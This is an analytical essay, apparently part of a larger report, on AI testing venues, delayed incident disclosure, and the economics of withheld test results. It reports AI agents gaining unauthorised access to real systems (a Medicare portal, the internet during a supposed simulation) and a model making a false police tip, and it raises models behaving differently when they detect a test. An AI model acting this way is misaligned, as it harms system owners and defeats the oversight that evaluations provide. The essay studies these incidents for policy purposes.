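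### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied that it dismissed them over safety concerns or for speaking out.

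The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator can still share information the company has good reason to protect, and a company can use a confidentiality policy to punish unwelcome candour. Outsiders can't judge which happened here without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised.

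METR published its Hugging Face findings six weeks before the dismissals, so the dismissals cannot have changed them. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, the dismissals could make staff more careful about what they tell the next investigator. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

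### Good reasons for withholding details

Companies sometimes have to keep details of an incident private. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also gives less detail than it otherwise would have, but Anthropic notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House.

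That reasoning justifies keeping a weakness from the public but not from the organisation that needs to fix it. Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its portal on 15 September. The portal had apparently been open to the same kind of attack for almost three months, and OpenAI had known about the problem for the last month of that time.

The first findings of an investigation are often wrong, so a company may also want to avoid raising a false alarm. It can still tell the affected organisation privately and correct the details later.

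### Lax venues or late detection?

Late detection explains most of the delay in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases. Companies can easily miss such incidents. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, which Anthropic found in August only because staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR.

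Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic published the fourth case itself, which a company trying to hide incidents would probably not have done, though the seven-month gap suggests its routine checks were poor.

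The British test also makes it harder to blame slow disclosure on permissive conditions alone. The institute's agents had open internet access and fewer safeguards than usual, yet it disclosed what they had done within a week. However, it had far less to search than OpenAI, whose review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The institute also had no product to sell, although publishing the report was still embarrassing for it. Shepparton News, an Australian newspaper, took the incident as a sign of lax safeguards around agent testing.

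Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic chose where to run these tests to avoid reporting rules, so jurisdiction shopping is a poor explanation for the delays. Lenient rules for internal testing may still have contributed, because the state laws largely let each company decide how closely to monitor its own agents. After the Australian breaches, OpenAI added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring. If a rule had required such measures beforehand, OpenAI might have caught the agents sooner, whereas a reporting deadline cannot speed up detection. OpenAI also waited at least 29 days before emailing Services Australia, which late detection does not explain. A duty to promptly notify the owner of an affected system would have addressed that delay.

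## What the cases share, and when lenient testing misleads

Like the Medicare breach, the earlier cases involved both ignorance and delay or secrecy, to varying degrees. In the table, "none known" means only that nobody has reported a gap.

| Case | Why the developer tested there | What it did not measure | What it did not disclose | What exposed the gap | Could a receiving regulator allow for it? |
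|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber in Arizona | Would not accept California's permit | How often operators looked away | Intervention rates | Leaks, then a fatal crash | No regulator reviewed the tests beforehand |
| Tesla in Texas | Headquarters there; disliked California's rules | None known | Total mileage, remote takeovers and, until May 2026, crash narratives | Visible redactions in federal records | Partly: NHTSA could read the narratives and ask for mileage |
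| Amazon drones abroad | Slow American approval | Unknown | Flight hours, crashes, lost links | Omissions in Amazon's testimony | Hardly, as the designs kept changing |
| American drone test sites | Permission for complex flights | Varied by company | Customers' results | A government audit | Partly, from the flight log |
| Zipline in Africa | American rules would have kept the service small | Performance in crowded airspace | Near misses, lost links, flights by country | Omissions in the company's slides | Yes, with its own tests and conditions |
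| TOPCAT in Russia and Georgia | Fast recruitment | Whether patients had heart failure and took the pills | Event rates by country, until the trial ended | Regional comparison, then stored blood | Yes, from the published regional results |
| Sintilimab in China | Developer's home market | Benefit over current American treatment | None known | FDA review | Yes, by asking for further trials |
| Herpes vaccine on St Kitts | To avoid American review | Viral shedding; later symptoms of some who reported harm | Full results | Participants and reporters | Only by rejecting the data |
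| Minicircle in Próspera | Probably the light rules | Results in an untreated group | Its planned outcomes, until the trial had ended | Date of registration | Hardly |
| British financial sandbox | Access to British customers | Long-term effects on customers | Complaints, refunds, losses | Omissions in the FCA's report | The FCA supervised the tests itself |
| Upstart's lending model | Protection from enforcement | Comparison with a real bank's model | Results of discrimination tests | An advocacy group, then a monitor | Yes, but the CFPB did not repeat the analysis |
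| Doctronic in Utah | The state waived some rules | Patients' later health | Where refill requests failed | Journalists | Partly, by reviewing decisions |
| Meta on Chatbot Arena | A popular ranking with private entries | None known | Scores of its other variants | Outside researchers | Only by knowing the number of entries |
| OpenAI's agent tests | Its own network | What the agents were doing at the time | The Medicare breach, for at least 29 days | Hugging Face; a search of old records | No, Australia heard too late |
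| Anthropic's false police tip | Its own evaluation | The tip, for over two months | Little, once found | Anthropic's own review | Only after the delay |
| British institute's hacking test | Its own evaluation | None known | None known | The institute's own staff | Yes, from its report |

Doctronic's reports to Utah are the clearest example of a venue's own rules exposing a gap, but journalists still had to make the figures public. In the other cases, gaps usually came to light through a leak, an audit, a curious outsider or an accident.

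### Evidence nobody collected and evidence somebody withheld

Uber counted how often its drivers took over but kept the figures private, so a leak could reveal them. William Halford did not measure viral shedding in his St Kitts trial, so getting that data would require another trial, not a leak or a court order.

Some evidence was collected but not examined at the time, including most of Uber's footage of its operators, TOPCAT's stored blood samples and OpenAI's old records. A duty to keep raw records lets an investigator ask questions that nobody thought of during the test. It therefore looks like a cheap safeguard, although it can conflict with privacy.

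A regulator can demand results that a developer is withholding, but if the test was never run, someone has to run it. The regulator therefore first needs to know whether the results exist. This is fairly easy under strict rules, because a developer that had to measure something should have the result. Under lenient rules, a developer that shows no results may have bad ones or none, and outsiders often can't tell which. Economists have worked out what outsiders should conclude in that case.

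### Why silence should count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the label says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". If the label says "at least six", the box must hold exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague, even if it is a monopolist with no honest competitor to expose it.

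Smith explains the same logic with student grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would look better by revealing their grades. Once they do, the silent average falls to 2.45, and students between 2.45 and 2.9 have a reason to reveal theirs. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain by revealing a grade.

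In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misstate them. Buyers respond with extreme scepticism, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. But Milgrom points out that this assumes buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", as well as the facts themselves. He suggests that a more realistic model would make the number of facts uncertain and impossible to check.

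### How much a developer can hide

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when publishing it would not hurt their firm's future earnings. In the version Smith sets out, some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer has verifiable evidence of the quality with probability p, regardless of how good the product is. Outsiders value a silent developer's product at T, the average quality of all the products whose developers stay silent. A developer with evidence publishes a result above T and hides a result below it. To find T:

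1. A share 1 − p of developers have no evidence. Their products average 1/2.
2. A share pT have evidence and hide it. Their products lie between 0 and T, so they average T/2.
3. The average over both groups is T = [(1 − p)/2 + pT²/2] / [(1 − p) + pT].
4. Multiplying out gives pT² + 2(1 − p)T − (1 − p) = 0.
5. The positive solution is T = [√(1 − p) − (1 − p)] / p.

| Chance that the developer has evidence (p) | Hides results below (T) | Share of all developers hiding a result | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
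|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

As more developers have evidence, silence becomes more suspicious, and developers can hide only worse results. The share of developers hiding a result still barely changes between p = 0.5 and p = 0.9, because more of them have one to hide.

Lenient rules can lower p, the probability that a developer has made a given measurement, or at least outsiders' estimate of it. If no rule requires the measurement, outsiders will readily believe that the developer never made it. A rule that required developers to measure something but not to publish the result would therefore still reduce what they could hide, as long as outsiders knew about the rule.

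Outsiders in this model are right on average, but they misjudge individual products. When p is 0.5, products whose developers hide evidence average 0.21, and products whose developers have no evidence average 0.5. Outsiders value both at 0.41. This undervalues the developers that really have no evidence, so they have a reason to welcome rules that let them prove they are not hiding evidence.

Real people may not be suspicious enough of silence. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes a laboratory experiment by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, in which participants disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. If outsiders treated silence as a sign of average quality, developers in the worked example would hide everything below 0.5. With p at 0.9, silent developers' products would average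 0.30 while outsiders assumed 0.50. Withholding misleads the public most when nearly every developer has run the test and the public does not realise it.

### When publishing has a cost

Developers may also stay silent because publishing is expensive or helps competitors. Suppose every developer has evidence, but publishing lowers a developer's payoff by c, measured on the same scale as quality. A developer at the threshold T gets T − c by publishing and T/2 by staying silent. These are equal when T = 2c, so if c were 0.1, developers would hide everything below 0.2.

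Developers may disclose all their results even when doing so has a commercial cost. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure fails only if some developers would do worse by publishing than by letting everyone assume the worst. A regulator should therefore ask how large a claimed cost is and which results it applies to.

Tesla claimed this kind of harm when it redacted all its crash narratives, including the favourable ones. Redacting everything also helped Tesla, because readers would have guessed what the other narratives contained if it had published only the favourable ones.

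The timing of a disclosure can also reveal what a company knew. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) consider managers who stay silent until investors learn bad news elsewhere, then publish information showing that things are less bad than feared. Investors can conclude that the managers had the information earlier. Tesla's release of its narratives in May 2026 partly fits this pattern, since it came three months after journalists published an alarming estimate of the company's crash rate. But everyone already knew that Tesla had the narratives.

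### What a public register changes

Outsiders can use a public register of tests to see who has run one. If a developer registers a test and never publishes the result, outsiders know that a result exists and should assume it was poor.

Even an incomplete register helps. Suppose half of all developers run a test and the register lists 80% of those tests. The 40% of developers with listed tests now publish their results. Another 10% have unlisted tests and 50% have none, so one in six developers missing from the register has evidence. By the same formula, developers with unlisted tests hide results below 0.48, up slightly from 0.41 without the register. But the share of all developers hiding a result falls from 21% to about 5%.

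As with clinical trials, a register of tests only works if developers register each test before they see the results. The register also has to cover tests in every country, or a developer could run its riskiest ones where registration isn't required.

### When early test sites flatter a product

A developer can publish every result and still mislead people if its test sites are unusual. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, measured this problem using experiments by Opower, a company that sent households letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to save. By February 2013, Opower had run 111 randomised experiments with 58 American electricity companies, covering 8.6 million households. The letters were much the same everywhere, so most of the variation in savings probably came from differences between the people and places.

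Allcott used detailed data from the first 10 sites to predict the savings at the next 101. The first 10 saved about 1.7% of their electricity on average, and the later sites saved 1.26%. Allcott adjusted for differences between households, such as home size, in two standard ways, but the predictions were still too high by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points. In a national programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

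One adjustment made the prediction worse. Homes with electric heating had saved more at the early sites, and the later sites had more of these homes, so the method predicted larger savings there. The actual savings were smaller because the sites differed in ways that the household data did not capture.

Chance is unlikely to explain the two errors. The savings had a standard deviation of 0.45 points across sites, so the average of 10 randomly chosen sites would typically be off by about 0.45/√10, or 0.14 points. The smaller error is almost three times that.

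Companies in richer and more environmentally minded areas adopted the programme earlier, and their customers responded more strongly. Many companies also began with households that used a lot of electricity and had more to save. For-profit companies tended to join later and got smaller savings. Starting where a programme works best is sensible and requires no deception, but it makes the early results a poor guide to the rest of the country.

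The bias is the average result at the test sites minus the average result where people will use the product. If there are only two kinds of place, A and B, this becomes:

bias = (share of A in tests − share of A in use) × (result in A − result in B)

In an invented example, a delivery drone fails once per 10,000 flights in open country and five times per 10,000 in towns. Open country accounts for 90% of the test flights but only 30% of later deliveries. The tests therefore show 1.4 failures per 10,000 flights, while the rate in use will be 3.8. The bias is (0.9 − 0.3) × (1 − 5) = −2.4 failures per 10,000 flights.

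A regulator that knew all four numbers could correct this estimate. This is harder in cases like Opower's, where nobody has measured the differences that matter. Even after 111 experiments, Allcott thought an unbiased prediction for the whole country might be impossible. Choosing a large number of sites at random would remove the bias, but developers rarely do this.

Medicine has the same difficulty even without foreign sites. Allcott describes two large 1990s trials of an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck. Only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates could take part. After the trials showed that the operation worked fairly well, its use nearly doubled, but patients at hospitals outside the trials died significantly more often. Drugs might have been better for some of them.

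Allcott found that, for Opower, randomised experiments at other sites predicted a site's savings better than weaker studies at the site itself. A well-run foreign trial may therefore be more useful to a regulator than a poor domestic one, as long as the regulator considers how the two populations differ.

### When the best result is more informative than a random one

Selection can also improve evidence. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees one random result with one who sees the highest of several. Each result is the true quality plus a random error. The highest result exaggerates quality, but an evaluator who knows how many results there were can subtract the expected exaggeration. If the errors are normally distributed, the corrected figure is more accurate than a single random result, because the highest of several results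 varies less than a single result does.

The highest score among 27 equally good entries on a ranking is expected to exaggerate their quality by about two standard deviations, but its spread is only about half that of a single score. A reader who knew about all 27 entries could therefore subtract the expected exaggeration and get a better estimate than from a single entry chosen without regard to its score. The average of all 27 scores would be better still, with about a fifth of a single score's spread.

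Several conditions have to hold:

- **Very high errors must be rare enough.** Normal and logistic errors qualify. With exponential errors, which produce more extreme high results, the highest of 27 varies about 27% more than a single result, so selection makes the evidence worse. Formally, if F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, selection helps when the logarithm of −log F is concave and harms when it is convex.
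- **The evaluator must know about the selection.** This includes knowing the number of results, or being able to work it out from the developer's incentives.
- **The comparison must be between equal numbers of visible results.** One selected result can beat one random result, but it does not follow that it beats a full report.
- **The developer must choose among genuine results.** It cannot invent or alter them.

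The effect of selective reporting also depends on how the results are selected. When errors are normally distributed, an evaluator benefits from seeing the best of a known number of results but is harmed by seeing only those that pass a fixed threshold. A journal that publishes only statistically significant findings is closer to the second case.

In France, candidates for some teaching posts draw two topics and choose which one to be examined on. Under the right conditions, an examiner learns more from this than from assigning a topic at random. Di Tillio and colleagues also show that an evaluator can sometimes save money by agreeing to look at only one result, since the other party then has a reason to pay for many tests and submit the best. Before relying on this, a regulator would need a good idea of how many tests the developer had run.

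### Which assumptions hold for AI evaluations

Outsiders can be fairly sure that a large AI developer has tested for the best-known dangers, since California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. If a summary leaves out a test that the company normally reports, readers have good reason to suspect a poor result. They can infer much less when a company doesn't mention an unusual test, or a model it only uses internally, because they may not know that the test or model exists.

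Grossman and Milgrom also assume that outsiders can check what a developer publishes. Researchers can repeat many tests on a released model, but usually not on an early version or one with its safeguards switched off. For those tests, they depend on the company's honesty and on laws against false statements. The EU's AI Office is better placed to check because it receives detailed results and samples.

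Dye's model treats having evidence as a matter of luck, but an AI developer can decide how hard to look. In the model, a developer never loses by running a free private test, because it can publish a good result and hide a bad one. In practice, learning of a problem can create duties. In California and New York, the time limit for reporting an incident starts when the developer learns of it, which gives a careless company a reason not to search its records. There is no evidence that this led OpenAI or Anthropic to avoid looking.

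The models also assume that everyone agrees on which results are good. But a finding that an AI model is dangerous can count against its safety while also showing its developer's technical progress. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it restricted access to the model while helping defenders fix them. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

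Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that can publish proof of a danger so that others can protect themselves. A rival may take the warning as a sign that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. In the model, the most advanced laboratories lose the most from this, so they withhold warnings more often, which can conceal their technical success.

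Suppose a warning adds 4 to a laboratory's payoff, and a rival's acceleration subtracts 6 if the laboratory is advanced and 2 if it is less advanced. Preparing the warning subtracts an amount that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20. Half of the laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, and the rival gains from speeding up only if it sees at least a 40% chance that the sender is advanced. In Ding's equilibrium, advanced laboratories report 11% of their dangerous findings and less advanced ones report 17%, while the rival speeds up after 29% of warnings. Doubling the value of a warning to 8, for example through a subsidy, doubles all three percentages.

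Ding shows that voluntary warnings still reduce the overall risk, despite the faster race, if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would also harm itself. Adding a confidential channel can also make rivals less likely to speed up after each public warning. This supports letting companies report some dangers privately to the government, as California does for dangers from internal use. The model does not show how often rivals speed up after a warning, and Ding acknowledges that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

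For AI, site selection bias depends more on the tasks, tools and users in a test than on geography. An agent without internet access has fewer ways to cause harm, just as a drone flown over open country puts fewer people at risk. The companies that invite outside testers may also be unusually careful, like the electricity companies that joined Opower early.

The result on strategic selection applies best to scores averaged over many votes or questions, because their errors are often close to normally distributed. Even with these scores, readers seldom know how many variants a company tried.

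Tests for rare failures need a different correction. If a model completes 1,000 runs without a dangerous action, the calculation used for Zipline's flights gives an upper limit of about 3 dangerous actions per 1,000 runs. If the developer ran 27 such tests on the same model and published only a clean one, the limit rises to about 6 per 1,000. If all 27 were clean, the limit would fall to about 0.1 per 1,000. A company with a good record therefore gains a lot by publishing the number of attempts.

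Unlike a drug or a drone, an AI model may also behave differently when it detects a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that researchers should use game theory to examine whether evaluations support claims of safety. The economics of testing and monitoring would help, but according to the paper, AI evaluations are likely to differ from other kinds in some ways. A register of tests would not solve this problem, because a developer could publish every result and still not know how the model acts when it does not detect a test. Monitoring the model in ordinary use would provide some evidence of that behaviour.
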